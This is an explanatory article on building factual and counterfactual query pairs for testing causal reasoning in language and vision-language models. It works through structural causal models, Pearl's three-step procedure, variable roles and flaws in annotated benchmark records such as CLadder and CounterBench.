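# Counterfactual Reasoning Benchmarks for Language and Vision Models: How Factual and Counterfactual Query Pairs Are Built

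## What a factual and counterfactual query pair is

A counterfactual question asks how a particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. For example, would the patient have recovered without the drug? Would the ball have reached the wall if the red block had not been in its way? Such questions are common in medicine and law. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of civil courts, where a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have happened "but for" the defendant's action.

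Researchers test counterfactual reasoning in language models, which work with text, and in vision-language models, which also take in images or video. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method for scoring the answers. Many of these benchmarks can be laid out as query pairs, each made up of two questions about one case. The factual query asks about the case as the text, image or video presents it. The counterfactual query changes one thing about the case and asks what would happen as a result.

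A query pair tests whether a model works out the effect of the change or relies on facts and associations recalled from training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of What If* that good scores on causal tasks have not settled this. They add that models often revert to real-world assumptions when a question asks them to suppose something else. Their benchmark has 220 open-ended what-if questions with no single correct answer, so they grade the explanation rather than the conclusion. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models they tested, scored about 65 out of 100. A query pair is a narrower test, since its case must be specific enough for both questions to have a right answer.

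### The parts of a case

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student from a low-income family who has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 on an exam. What would the score have been with tutoring?

Tutoring is the exposure, X, which medical researchers usually call the "treatment". The counterfactual query changes its value, which is 0 without tutoring and 1 with it. The exam score is the outcome, Y, which the question asks about. Study time is a mediator, M, because part of tutoring's effect passes through it. A tutored student may study more, and more study raises the score. Family income is a covariate, Z. Its value is set before the exposure, and it may influence both who gets a tutor and who does well in exams.

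Each variable's role determines how a solver handles it. The solver gives X a new value, keeps Z at its old value, and recalculates M and Y. A solver that mistook study time for a covariate would keep it at 5 hours and get a different score.

A causal graph draws these relations as arrows from causes to effects. In the tutoring graph, arrows run from income to tutoring and to the score, from tutoring to study time, and from study time to the score. Another arrow runs directly from tutoring to the score, because a tutor can affect the score without adding study hours, for example by teaching exam technique. The arrows may not form a cycle, so nothing in the graph can cause itself, even indirectly.

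The graph shows what influences what, but it can't turn 78 into 85. For that a solver needs a structural causal model, which puts an equation behind the arrows. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four components:

- a set of background variables, U, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set of variables inside the model, V, such as X, M and Y;
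- a function for every variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The background variables stand for everything about this student that the graph leaves out, perhaps unusual diligence or a lucky choice of exam questions. Because of them, two untutored students from equally poor families can still get different scores.

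Yang and colleagues state that tutoring would have brought the student to 9 hours and 85 points, but they do not write out the equations behind those figures. The two equations below are an illustration that reproduces them for low-income students:

M = 4 + 4X + U_M

Y = 70 + 1.5M + X + U_Y

Income stays low throughout, so the constants 4 and 70 already include its effect. An untutored student in this group studies 4 hours on average. Tutoring adds 4 more hours, each hour of study adds 1.5 points, and tutoring also adds 1 point directly. U_M and U_Y measure how far a particular student departs from the average, and both average zero across the group. X is determined by family income and a separate background factor through another equation, which can be left unspecified here.

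### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which the tutoring example can illustrate. An observational question asks what one fact suggests about another, such as what tutored students tend to score. Its notation is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where X happens to be x. An interventional question asks what an action would bring about, such as what low-income students would score if a school gave all of them a tutor. Its notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. A counterfactual question asks how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. This student had no tutor and scored 78, so what would the same student have scored with one? Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x,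 given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

The three can give very different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with an invented drug. In their model, some people have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant people show a certain symptom. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with the symptom. An observer would see that 74% of the people who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, and would probably recommend it. But the drug looks good only because resistant people get it more often. On average it does harm, since 25% of people would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody could.

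The counterfactual question is about the people who didn't take the drug and died. About 2% of them would have lived if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate this figure from the same equations as the 25%, and the two differ only because the 2% applies to people already known to have died without the drug. Only resistant people survive with the drug, and they make up a quarter of the population but hardly any of those who died untreated.

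Information from a lower level generally does not answer a question at a higher one. Sales records do not show what customers will do when a shop doubles its prices. Even a perfect drug trial does not show how the treated patients would have fared untreated, because, as Pearl notes, nobody can run the trial again on the same people. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that only one of an individual's two possible outcomes can be observed at any one moment. A benchmark designer can look up the answer to a factual query, but has to get the counterfactual answer from another source, such as a set of equations, a simulator or human judgement.

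In ordinary English, a small change of wording can move a question from one level to another. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, borrows a pair of sentences from the philosophy of language. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The first sentence reasons from the known fact that Kennedy was killed, while the second goes back to before the killing and doesn't assume that it still happens.

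Text benchmarks also have to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, contrast "What if I do...?" with "What if I had done...?" and warn that an intervention in a text benchmark usually means a new event added to a story, which is looser than the formal sense. *METER* (2026), a benchmark that asks several kinds of causal question about one passage, includes a medical example. The interventional question introduces a procedure that opens a blocked heart artery, and the model has to reason from the cleared blockage to restored blood flow. The counterfactual question reverses a condition stated in the passage, and the model has to conclude that the damage would not have occurred.

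### Abduction, intervention and prediction

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, and their order matters.

The first step, abduction, infers the background factors from the factual case. The student studied 5 hours without tutoring, so 5 = 4 + 0 + U_M. U_M is therefore 1, so this student studies an hour more than the average untutored student. Likewise, 78 = 70 + 7.5 + 0 + U_Y, so U_Y is 0.5.

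The next step is intervention, which Pearl calls "action". The solver sets X to 1 and removes the equation that normally determines it. Low income may have been the reason the student had no tutor, but it no longer affects X. The student's income keeps its value and its other effects.

The prediction step then solves the remaining equations with the new exposure and the old background factors. Study time becomes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 hours. The score becomes 70 + 13.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 85, seven points more than the student actually got.

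Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) keep this order visible in *MultiVerse*, a programming system for causal queries, by writing the evidence before the intervention. Reversing the order changes which student the question is about. A student who studies 5 hours and scores 78 *with* a tutor has U_M = −3 and U_Y = −0.5, and is much less diligent than the one in the story. Perov and colleagues also require the solver to update everything downstream of the changed variable before reading off the answer, which here means study time as well as the score.

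The known hours and score affect the calculation only through the background factors. In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), the last step computes f_Y(a′, x, u), where a′ is the new value of the exposure and u is the background value inferred for this individual. The general formula in Yang and colleagues has no u, so it cannot include abduction.

Someone could instead reason that if this student had had a tutor, the family must have had more money, and the score would have been higher for that reason too. This is backtracking, which explains the supposed change by altering what came before it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts this with the standard approach, which assumes the same background conditions in both versions of the case and modifies a causal law instead. Pearl's procedure takes the standard approach, and a query writer can steer readers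 towards it, for instance by supposing that a charity had offered the student a free tutor.

The answer also depends on the model. Hardt and Recht, in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), stress that the three steps define what a counterfactual is within a given model, and that the result can depend on how the background factors enter. Suppose diligence multiplies study time instead of adding to it, so that M = (4 + 4X) × U_M. The observed 5 hours then give U_M = 1.25, so study time with tutoring is 10 hours and the score is 86.5. Both versions fit the factual case, so 85 is the correct answer only if the query or its accompanying material specifies the additive version.

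### What the wrong answers show

With the original equations, three common mistakes lead to three different scores.

| Answer | What the solver did | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Completed all three steps | 70 + 1.5 × 9 + 1 + 0.5 |
| 78 | Copied the factual answer | None |
| 79 | Changed X but left study time at 5 hours | 70 + 1.5 × 5 + 1 + 0.5 |
| 83 | Skipped abduction and treated the student as average | 70 + 1.5 × 8 + 1 + 0 |

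83 is the average score low-income students would get if they all had tutors, so it correctly answers a different question. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives the general rule that the procedure answers an interventional question when the abduction step is empty and an observational question when the action step is empty. A model that answers 83 may therefore have applied the equations correctly but ignored the facts about the individual student.

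Other errors are harder to identify because they produce the same answer. A model that omits tutoring's direct effect gets 84, and so does one that subtracts the student's extra half point instead of adding it. Different coefficients would separate the two, so it helps to work out the likely wrong answers before choosing the numbers. Yes-or-no questions make errors even harder to detect. If the query is only whether the tutored student would have reached a pass mark of 80, then 83 and 85 both lead to "yes", and the answer doesn't reveal the missing abduction.

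### What the second question adds

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model can reason counterfactually. If the question is whether tutoring would have raised the score, the model can answer "yes" from the common belief that tutoring helps, without using any information about this student. The answer 85 could also come from memory, since the example is in print. A correct answer to the factual query is even weaker evidence, because the text gives the 78.

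Existing test sets have this weakness too. Advanced models do very well on CRASS, a collection of 274 what-if questions, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that this shows robust counterfactual reasoning. A typical CRASS item gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it. Real cases tend to be longer, with several interacting events and some factors that nobody observed.

A matched pair rules out some simple explanations for a correct answer. A model that outputs 78 for both queries has not applied the change, while one that outputs 85 for both has replaced the actual score with the hypothetical one. It helps to include both answer-changing and answer-preserving pairs. With a pass mark of 80, the student fails in fact but would have passed with tutoring, so the answer changes. With a pass mark of 75, the student passes either way, so the answer is preserved. If every pair were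 answer-changing, a model could do well by reversing its answer whenever a query contained "what if".

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) gives an early example. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could both tell accurately whether a number was divisible by 6, but only GPT-4 kept its error rate low when the questions were counterfactual. The factual questions alone would have made the two models, both now long out of date, look equally capable.

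Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* that separate scores for factual and counterfactual queries can still mislead. Suppose two models each answer 100 query pairs. The first gets only the factual query right in 50 pairs and only the counterfactual query right in the other 50. The second gets both right in 50 pairs and both wrong in the other 50. Both models score 50% on each kind of query, but their pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers correct, is 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

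Hüyük and colleagues care about this because many causal judgements depend on both answers. A cause was necessary for an effect if the two occurred together and the effect would not have occurred without the cause. With the pass mark at 80, the lack of tutoring was necessary for the student's failure. To reach that conclusion, a model has to determine both that the student failed without tutoring and that the student would have passed with it.

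Correct answers to both queries are harder to explain by recall than a correct answer to one, because the model would have to recall the right answer for each version of the same case. They still don't prove inference, since the model may have seen the whole pair in training, and random guessing gets both answers right a quarter of the time on yes-or-no questions.

Some benchmarks use the word "counterfactual" for a different kind of change. The 11 datasets that Yang and colleagues brought together include 6,000 arithmetic problems in which the counterfactual condition is a new number base. For example, 5 + 6 is 11 in base ten and 12 in base nine. The new base changes a general rule rather than an event in a particular case, and there are no background factors to infer. Other test sets only replace the names in a problem, which normally doesn't change the correct answer. Such changes can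 show that a model relies on familiar rules or wording, but they don't test whether it can work out what one altered event would have done to the student who scored 78.

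## Choosing the exposure, covariates, mediator and outcome

The roles in the tutoring example are easy to see because Yang and colleagues built the example around them. A designer who starts from a story, a photograph or a computer program has to work out which variable plays which role. A mistake can put a wrong answer in the answer key, and a model that reasons correctly then loses marks.

Yang and colleagues identified the exposure, covariates, mediator and outcome in 11 existing datasets, which contain about 48,000 items in total. They did this once for the factual case and once for the counterfactual case, and drew a causal graph for each. Their appendix contains twelve of these annotated records, one from each dataset and a second from the arithmetic set. The records vary a good deal in quality, so they show both how the rules for each role work and how easily annotators can break them.

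### The exposure

The exposure has to be a single variable with two clear values, the one it actually had and the one the counterfactual query gives it. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) asks language models to rewrite short stories after a hypothetical change. In one story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. The query asks what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead.

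The exposure is the treatment the doctor chooses, and its two values are surgery and physiotherapy. If the query only supposed that he hadn't scheduled surgery, the second value would be unclear. He might have put the leg in plaster, ordered another scan or sent the patient home, and each choice leads to a different story.

A writer can check the exposure by completing the sentence "The ___ was ___, but suppose it had been ___," as in "The treatment was surgery, but suppose it had been physiotherapy." If the second half only makes sense with a different noun, the writer has two variables.

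Changing one variable doesn't mean that only one thing ends up different, since the change has consequences. The trouble starts when a query makes two separate changes. Yang and colleagues include an example from Open-Critic, a dataset of correct and faulty programs. The correct program prints every combination of three digits from 0 to 9 that has no 5 and no repeated digit. It has three loops, one for each digit, and each loop runs through ten values. In the faulty version the second loop runs from 0 to 99 and the third contains only 0. The effect of each change is easy to calculate:

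| Change to the program | Lines printed |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Second loop widened to 0–99 | 6,984 |
| Third loop narrowed to 0 | 56 |
| Both changes | 776 |

One change adds thousands of lines and the other removes most of them. If the question were whether the faulty program prints more lines, a model that accounted for only the wider loop would get the right answer, "yes", by luck.

Making both changes at once also seems to have led to an error in the dataset's explanation, which attributes the missing combinations to the wider second loop. With only the second loop widened, the program still prints all 504 original lines. The change to the third loop causes all the omissions. Two query pairs, each changing one loop, would have shown this.

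### The covariates

A covariate gets its value before the exposure does and keeps that value in both queries. The broken bone in the surgeon's story is a covariate because it was there before he chose a treatment, it was his reason for choosing surgery, and it affects what happens to the patient afterwards.

When Raghavan and colleagues gave this story to Claude Opus 4.7, the model rewrote it so that the bone was intact. Physiotherapy would make sense for that patient, but the question was about the patient with the fracture. In the expected answer, the fracture stays, the surgeon recommends physiotherapy anyway, and the baffled staff refer the matter to the hospital's medical board.

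Some variables that come after the exposure must also be held fixed. In another of their stories, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. The counterfactual question is whether he would have seen the comet if he had played music. The clouds arrived after the drive, so they are not strictly a covariate, but they have to stay in the counterfactual because music doesn't affect the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro incorrectly changed the sky to clear.

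Raghavan and colleagues use a rule that covers both stories, which is that an edit should hold fixed everything that is not a consequence of the changed event. To apply it, a designer asks whether the exposure could have altered each variable. If it couldn't, the variable keeps its value, whether it came before or after the exposure.

A covariate also has to be part of the case. Poor eyesight may make someone miscount the plates in a photograph, but it doesn't affect how many plates are on the table.

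### The mediator

The mediator must be allowed to change when the exposure changes. In the tutoring example, a solver who treated study time as a covariate, and so held it fixed, got 79 instead of 85.

This mistake does more harm when the designer makes it, because 79 then becomes the official answer and a model that correctly works out 85 is marked wrong. With a pass mark of 80, the mistake also reverses the yes-or-no answer.

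The student would have scored 79 with a tutor but no extra study. A designer who wants to test this direct effect has to state in the query that study time stays at 5 hours.

The reader also needs a way to identify the mediator. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person who collapses while running a marathon, where the expected mediator is dehydration. With one prompting method, models answered "lack of training" or "overexertion" instead. Yang and colleagues object that the input doesn't directly support either answer, even though the input doesn't mention dehydration either.

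The rules exclude lack of training because it comes before the race, so running the race can't have caused it. Overexertion fits the rules as well as dehydration does, but a sentence saying that the runner had drunk nothing for three hours would make dehydration the better answer.

Some pairs have no mediator, and it is better to leave the role empty than to invent one.

### The outcome

The outcome must be a different variable from the exposure, and the material must determine its value in both the factual and counterfactual cases. One CoBe passage reports that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and probably acted alone. If Oswald had not fired, Kennedy would have lived through that day. This answer depends on the statement that Oswald probably acted alone, because without it the passage leaves open whether a second gunman would have fired.

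Raghavan and colleagues discarded stories where it was unclear whether one event caused another. When the outcome is a number, like the exam score, the material must include the equations as well as a clear causal link.

The material should also contain enough facts to infer the background factors. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that existing tests tend to skip this inference, called abduction, and so overstate how well models reason counterfactually.

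Once the roles are settled, the factual and counterfactual graphs should have the same variables under the same names. They differ only in the variables' values and in the arrows that point into the exposure, which the counterfactual graph omits because the query sets the exposure's value.

### A record that mostly works

The treasure chest record from CRASS, a collection of what-if questions, follows these rules fairly well. A woman opens a treasure chest, and the query is what would have happened if she hadn't. The correct option is that the chest would have remained closed.

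Yang and colleagues treat a woman's act of opening a chest as the exposure and the state of the chest as the outcome. The covariates are whether she has a key and whether she is physically able to open the chest. The mediator is the release of the lock.

The factual graph has nine arrows. Two of them run from the covariates, the woman's key and her strength, to the act of opening, since a person with a key and enough strength is more likely to open a chest. The counterfactual graph omits these two arrows and keeps the other seven. The woman still has her key and her strength, but they no longer affect whether she opens the chest. Both covariates still have arrows to the lock and to the final state of the chest.

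The mediator is called "lock mechanism release" in one graph and "lock state preservation" in the other, which makes it look like two variables. Calling it "state of the lock" in both graphs, with the values "released" and "locked", would show that only the value has changed.

The story also mentions neither a key nor a lock, so the annotators had to supply both. Such gaps are common in the collection. By Yang and colleagues' own assessment, covariates are only partly present in seven of the 11 datasets, and mediators in six. The correct answer also assumes that nobody else would have opened the chest. Opening a chest more or less means that it ends up open, so a model needs little causal knowledge to answer.

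### One quantity in several roles

The plate-counting record comes from CVQA, a set of questions about photographs. The picture shows one plate. The factual query is how many plates there are, and the counterfactual query is how many there would be with two more. The answers, 1 and 3, are correct.

In the factual version, the covariate is "original plate count (1)", the exposure is "current plate presence (1 unit)" and the outcome is "1". These roles are not distinct, because all three are the number of plates in the picture. The graph has arrows from the covariate to the exposure and from the exposure to the outcome, so it makes the plate count a cause of itself, which a causal graph is not supposed to allow.

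The counterfactual version changes the exposure from the number of plates to "addition of 2 plates", which is a different variable. The check sentence fails because "The number of plates was 1, but suppose it had been the addition of 2 plates" makes no sense.

The bear record has a similar overlap. One caption describes a grizzly bear with grass in the background, and the other has deer in the background. Yang and colleagues list "background context" as a covariate, which should stay fixed, but the background is what changes between the two captions.

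The record from CLOMO, a dataset about editing arguments, is flawed because it appears to treat nearly the same claim as both fixed and changed. The original argument is that the government is responsible for higher gasoline prices because its policies increased demand. A model has to edit the argument so that it depends on a different premise, that demand can't rise without pushing up prices. The exposure is which premise the argument needs, but Yang and colleagues also list an assumption about demand and prices as a covariate, which should stay fixed.

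The direction of cause and effect also looks wrong. Their outcome is whether the argument holds the government fully or partly responsible. The model edits this wording, which determines which premise the argument needs, so the arrow should run from the wording to the premise.

### Two variables in one role

In the red sandal record, also from CVQA, the picture shows a cart of shoes. The factual query is whether there is a red sandal, and the answer is "yes". The counterfactual query is whether there would be one if all the shoes were removed, and the answer is "no".

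The factual exposure is the presence of the red sandal, but the counterfactual exposure is a different variable, the removal of all shoes. The presence of the sandal is also the subject of the question. The exposure in both cases should be whether someone removes the shoes, with the values "no" and "yes".

The mediator is the fact that a sandal is a kind of shoe. Removing shoes from a cart doesn't change that fact, because it concerns the meaning of a word. The mediator should instead be the footwear left in the cart, which does change. The query should also say whether sandals count as shoes, because some readers would leave the sandal in the cart and answer "yes".

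One covariate is the viewer's "visual recognition capability". In the factual graph, an arrow runs from this capability to the presence of the red sandal. Taken literally, the arrow means that the viewer's ability to recognise objects influences what is in the cart.

The plate record also lists "visual counting capability" as a covariate. Its factual mediator is "visual plate detection mechanism" and its counterfactual mediator is "numerical addition operation". Both mediators are steps in answering the question and have nothing to do with how plates get onto a table.

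The word-order record, from a dataset called RNN-Typology, has the same weakness and probably also contains a mistake. The factual sentence, "Tim saw Lucas", has the verb in the middle, and the counterfactual sentence, "Tim Lucas saw", has it at the end. But the factual mediator is an operation that moves the verb to the end, and the counterfactual mediator is one that restores it to the middle.

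The two mediators appear to be swapped. Swapping them back would still leave an operation that restores the word order of a sentence that was never rearranged. The verb's position would be a better mediator because it has a definite value in each version.

Two of the code records, both using the faulty loop program described above, suggest where this confusion comes from. In the Open-Critic record, the exposure is an explanation of the code and the outcome is the code. The Code-Preference record reverses them. A model writes code in the first task and describes bugs in the second, so the annotation seems to treat the model's input as the exposure and its output as the outcome. Within the case itself, only the Code-Preference order makes sense, because changing the code changes which explanation is true.

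### Arrows left in place

Ten of the twelve records correctly remove the arrows into the exposure. The number-ordering and code-indexing records leave them in.

The number-ordering record comes from MalAlgoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with a reason for each option. The task is to put four numbers in order from highest to lowest, and the correct answer is C. In the counterfactual version, someone orders them from lowest to highest, which gives A. The exposure is the sort order, which has two clear values here. Yang and colleagues use the two remaining options to make more pairs with the same correct answer, including one in which someone sorts the numbers by their last digit only.

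In the counterfactual graph, however, an arrow still runs from the set of numbers to the ordering procedure. The query sets the procedure, so this arrow should have been removed. It didn't belong in the factual graph either, because the numbers 276, 254, 237 and 235 don't determine whether the sort is ascending or descending. The mediator, "descending comparison logic", is little more than another name for sorting from highest to lowest.

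In the code-indexing record, the exposure is whether a programming language numbers the items in a list from 0 or from 1. The program checks whether any two numbers in a list differ by less than a threshold, here 0.3. Arrows point into the exposure from the list, the threshold and the method of comparison. All three arrows remain in the counterfactual graph, although none of these variables could influence how a language numbers list items.

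The extra arrows matter because Yang and colleagues grade the graphs that models draw, so a model that correctly leaves out an arrow may lose marks. The arrows don't change the answers to either pair.

The same slip occurs in the diagram that introduces their method, where an online shop recommends products to a customer. The counterfactual query supposes that the customer saw no recommendation, but the list of counterfactual arrows still includes one from browsing history to whether the shop shows a recommendation.

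Another problem with the code-indexing record is that the answer is True in both versions. The list contains 3.9 and 4.0, which are close enough to pass the test. Numbering the items from 1 changes their labels, but the program still compares every pair. If it applies the new numbering consistently, both versions will give the same answer for any list, so a model that copies the factual answer will always be right.

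Answer-preserving pairs are useful when the benchmark also includes similar pairs whose answers change. If the exposure is the number at which list numbering starts, a better question would ask for item 1 of the list [10, 20, 30]. The answer is 20 if numbering starts at 0 and 10 if it starts at 1.

The twelve records can't show how common such faults are among the 48,000 items. But Yang and colleagues presumably chose them as good illustrations, and they don't report who assigned the roles or whether a second person checked them. The version sent for peer review already contained the gasoline and word-order records in the same form and the same roles for the red sandal, so reviewers either missed these problems or didn't insist on changes. Yang and colleagues don't appear to have published a correction or reply about these records.

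### Repairing the plate record

The smallest change that fixes the plate record keeps both questions and redefines the exposure as the number of plates someone adds, which is 0 in the factual question and 2 in the counterfactual one. The covariate is the number of plates at the start, which is 1 in both. There is no mediator, and the outcome is the total number of plates, which is 1 in the factual question and 3 in the counterfactual one.

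This version is correct, but it only tests whether a model can see one plate and add two. A short text to go with the picture makes the pair more demanding:

> The picture shows a table before lunch. Nobody added any plates. The cook, who had plenty of rolls, had already decided how many to put on each plate. Every plate got the same number, and the cook used four rolls in all.

The factual query is "How many rolls did the cook use?" and the answer is 4. The counterfactual query is "How many rolls would the cook have used if someone had added two more plates before lunch?" and the answer is 12.

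| Role | Original, factual | Original, counterfactual | Repaired, factual | Repaired, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (X) | Current plate presence (1 unit) | Addition of 2 plates | Plates added: 0 | Plates added: 2 |
| Covariate (Z) | Original plate count (1); visual counting capability | Original plate count (1); visual counting capability | Plates at the start: 1 | Plates at the start: 1 |
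| Mediator (M) | Visual plate detection mechanism | Numerical addition operation | Plates on the table at lunch: 1 | Plates on the table at lunch: 3 |
| Outcome (Y) | 1 | 3 | Rolls used: 4 | Rolls used: 12 |

The factual graph has four arrows between these variables:

- plates at the start → plates added, because someone who sees a single plate may fetch more;
- plates at the start → plates on the table;
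- plates added → plates on the table;
- plates on the table → rolls used.

The counterfactual graph drops the first arrow and keeps the other three. The number of rolls per plate, U, is a background factor that affects the number of rolls used. It stays the same in both versions because the cook chose it beforehand.

Two equations complete the model:

M = Z + X

Y = M × U

Abduction uses the picture and the text together. One plate and four rolls mean that U is 4. Intervention sets X to 2, and prediction then gives 3 plates and 3 × 4 = 12 rolls.

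The likely mistakes give different wrong answers. A model that adds two to the factual answer gets 6. One that treats "two more plates" as two plates in total gets 8, and one that skips abduction and defaults to one roll per plate gets 3.

A model that answers 4 may have copied the factual answer or kept the number of plates at 1. The outcome doesn't distinguish these errors, because adding plates affects the rolls only through the number of plates on the table. Likewise, a model that detects two plates in the picture calculates two rolls per plate, so its total for four plates is also 8.

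The original counterfactual question, how many plates there would be, helps here because it is now about the mediator. A model that answers "3 plates" and "4 rolls" has updated the mediator but failed to carry the change through to the outcome. A model that reaches 8 rolls by miscounting objects in the picture will report 4 plates instead of 2.

The same text also provides a pair in which the answer doesn't change. If someone had added the two plates after the cook finished, the cook would still have used four rolls.

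## Computing the answers from a known causal model

In the cook example, the answer of 12 rolls follows from two equations, M = Z + X and Y = M × U. A computer can do the same arithmetic for thousands of cases, so a designer can write the causal model first, calculate the answers from it, and then put the questions into words.

CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023) made this method popular. More than 20 other studies have used its data, according to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026).

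### From a graph to a question

One of CLadder's stories is about a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. Either spouse can set the alarm, and what the husband does affects what the wife does. A program turns this story into questions in five steps.

1. Draw the graph. Arrows run from the husband to the wife, from the husband to the alarm, and from the wife to the alarm.
2. Set the numbers. Every variable in CLadder is either true or false, so the program needs the probability of each one given its direct causes. Other benchmarks use logical rules or computer code here, and video benchmarks can use a physics simulator.
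3. Choose a query and compute the answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes this part of CLadder as a "causal engine", which takes the graph and the query and returns yes or no.
4. Put everything into words. Templates turn each arrow and each probability into a sentence, and add the question at the end.
5. Balance the answers. Asking whether the alarm becomes less likely to ring, instead of more likely, reverses the answer, so the program can produce similar numbers of each.

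The published set has 10,112 questions, 3,792 of them at Pearl's counterfactual level, according to *CRAwDAD* (2025). Some versions contradict common sense, and others replace the variables with invented words such as "zory" and "gwet" so that familiar facts don't help.

### Working out a direct and an indirect effect

CLadder includes two kinds of question about a story in which a husband can affect an alarm directly or through his wife, who is the mediator. One is whether he makes the alarm more likely to ring if the route through his wife is disregarded. The other is whether he makes it more likely to ring through his effect on her.

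The first question is about the natural direct effect (NDE). This is the change in the outcome if the exposure changed but the mediator stayed as it would have been without the change. The second is about the natural indirect effect (NIE), where the exposure stays as it was and only the mediator responds:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

E stands for an average. M(0) is what the wife would do if her husband didn't set the alarm, and M(1) is what she would do if he did. Y(1, M(0)) is whether the alarm would ring if he set it and she acted as though he hadn't. Nobody can observe this combination on any morning, so these quantities are counterfactual.

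Pearl shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that ordinary probabilities are enough to calculate the direct effect when the model has no hidden common causes. The same holds for the indirect effect:

NDE = Σ [P(Y=1 | X=1, m) − P(Y=1 | X=0, m)] × P(m | X=0)

NIE = Σ P(Y=1 | X=0, m) × [P(m | X=1) − P(m | X=0)]

The Σ means adding up the results for m = 0 and m = 1. The percentages below, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, give the chance that the alarm rings.

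| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 10% | 60% |
| Husband sets it | 50% | 90% |

Suppose also that the wife sets the alarm 80% of the time when her husband hasn't set it, and 30% of the time when he has.

NDE = 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.32

NIE = 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.25

The husband's own action makes the alarm 32 percentage points more likely to ring, but it also makes his wife less likely to set it, which lowers that probability by 25 points. The answer to the first question is "yes" and to the second "no".

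His overall effect is positive, since the alarm rings 62% of the time when he sets it and 50% when he doesn't. A model that only compared these two figures would get the first question right by luck and the second one wrong.

The overall effect is 12 points, although 32 and −25 add up to 7. The totals differ because the wife's action raises the chance of ringing by 50 points when her husband hasn't set the alarm, but by only 40 when he has. In the tutoring example, the direct effect of tutoring (1 point) and the effect of the extra study (6 points) did add up to the overall effect, because an hour of study added the same number of points with or without a tutor.

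These formulas depend on strong assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Three rule out unmeasured common causes of any two of the exposure, mediator and outcome. The fourth is that, given the measured covariates, what the wife would do in one scenario provides no information about how the alarm would behave in the other. CLadder's prompts include an instruction to imagine a world without any unmentioned factors, which is meant to satisfy all four assumptions.

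The resulting question is counterfactual by definition but needs no abduction, because it is about an average over many mornings rather than a particular morning whose background factors a solver could infer. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call a question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy can answer it. Of their randomly generated questions about natural direct and indirect effects, 95.5% were causally naive.

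CLadder also has questions about single cases, which are closer to query pairs. In one, blowing out a candle that has wax makes a room dark, and the candle has wax. The question is whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown the candle out, and the answer is "no". The matching factual query would be whether the room is dark after someone blows the candle out.

### Chains of invented events

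Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, built a whole benchmark from single-case questions. It has 1,200 of them, all with invented names, and every rule is a logical one, such as "Skrim or Druk causes Zimb". There are five types:

- basic questions remove one event;
- joint questions remove two events at once;
- nested questions remove one event and then, on top of that, another;
- conditional questions add an observation about what happened;
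- backdoor questions include an event that causes both the exposure and something further down the chain.

Each question involves 5 to 9 events, with 240 questions for each number of events. Exactly half the answers are "yes", both within each type and at each number of events. Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference took four hours to answer 200 of the questions and averaged 97.75%, so the questions are hard but solvable.

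One joint question has nine events. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk doesn't, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox happen if neither Nuv nor Splee happened?

Without Nuv, there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, which leads to Skrim, then Zimb, then Yurd, then Wrox, so the answer is "yes". Splee has no effect on any of the others.

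But Wrox would also occur *with* Nuv, because Druk would then happen and cause Zimb directly. Zimb happens if either Druk or Skrim does, and Skrim happens whenever Druk doesn't, so Zimb always happens and so does Wrox. A model could therefore ignore the supposed change and still answer correctly. A factual query about the same case would reveal this by showing that the pair is answer-preserving, but CounterBench doesn't include one.

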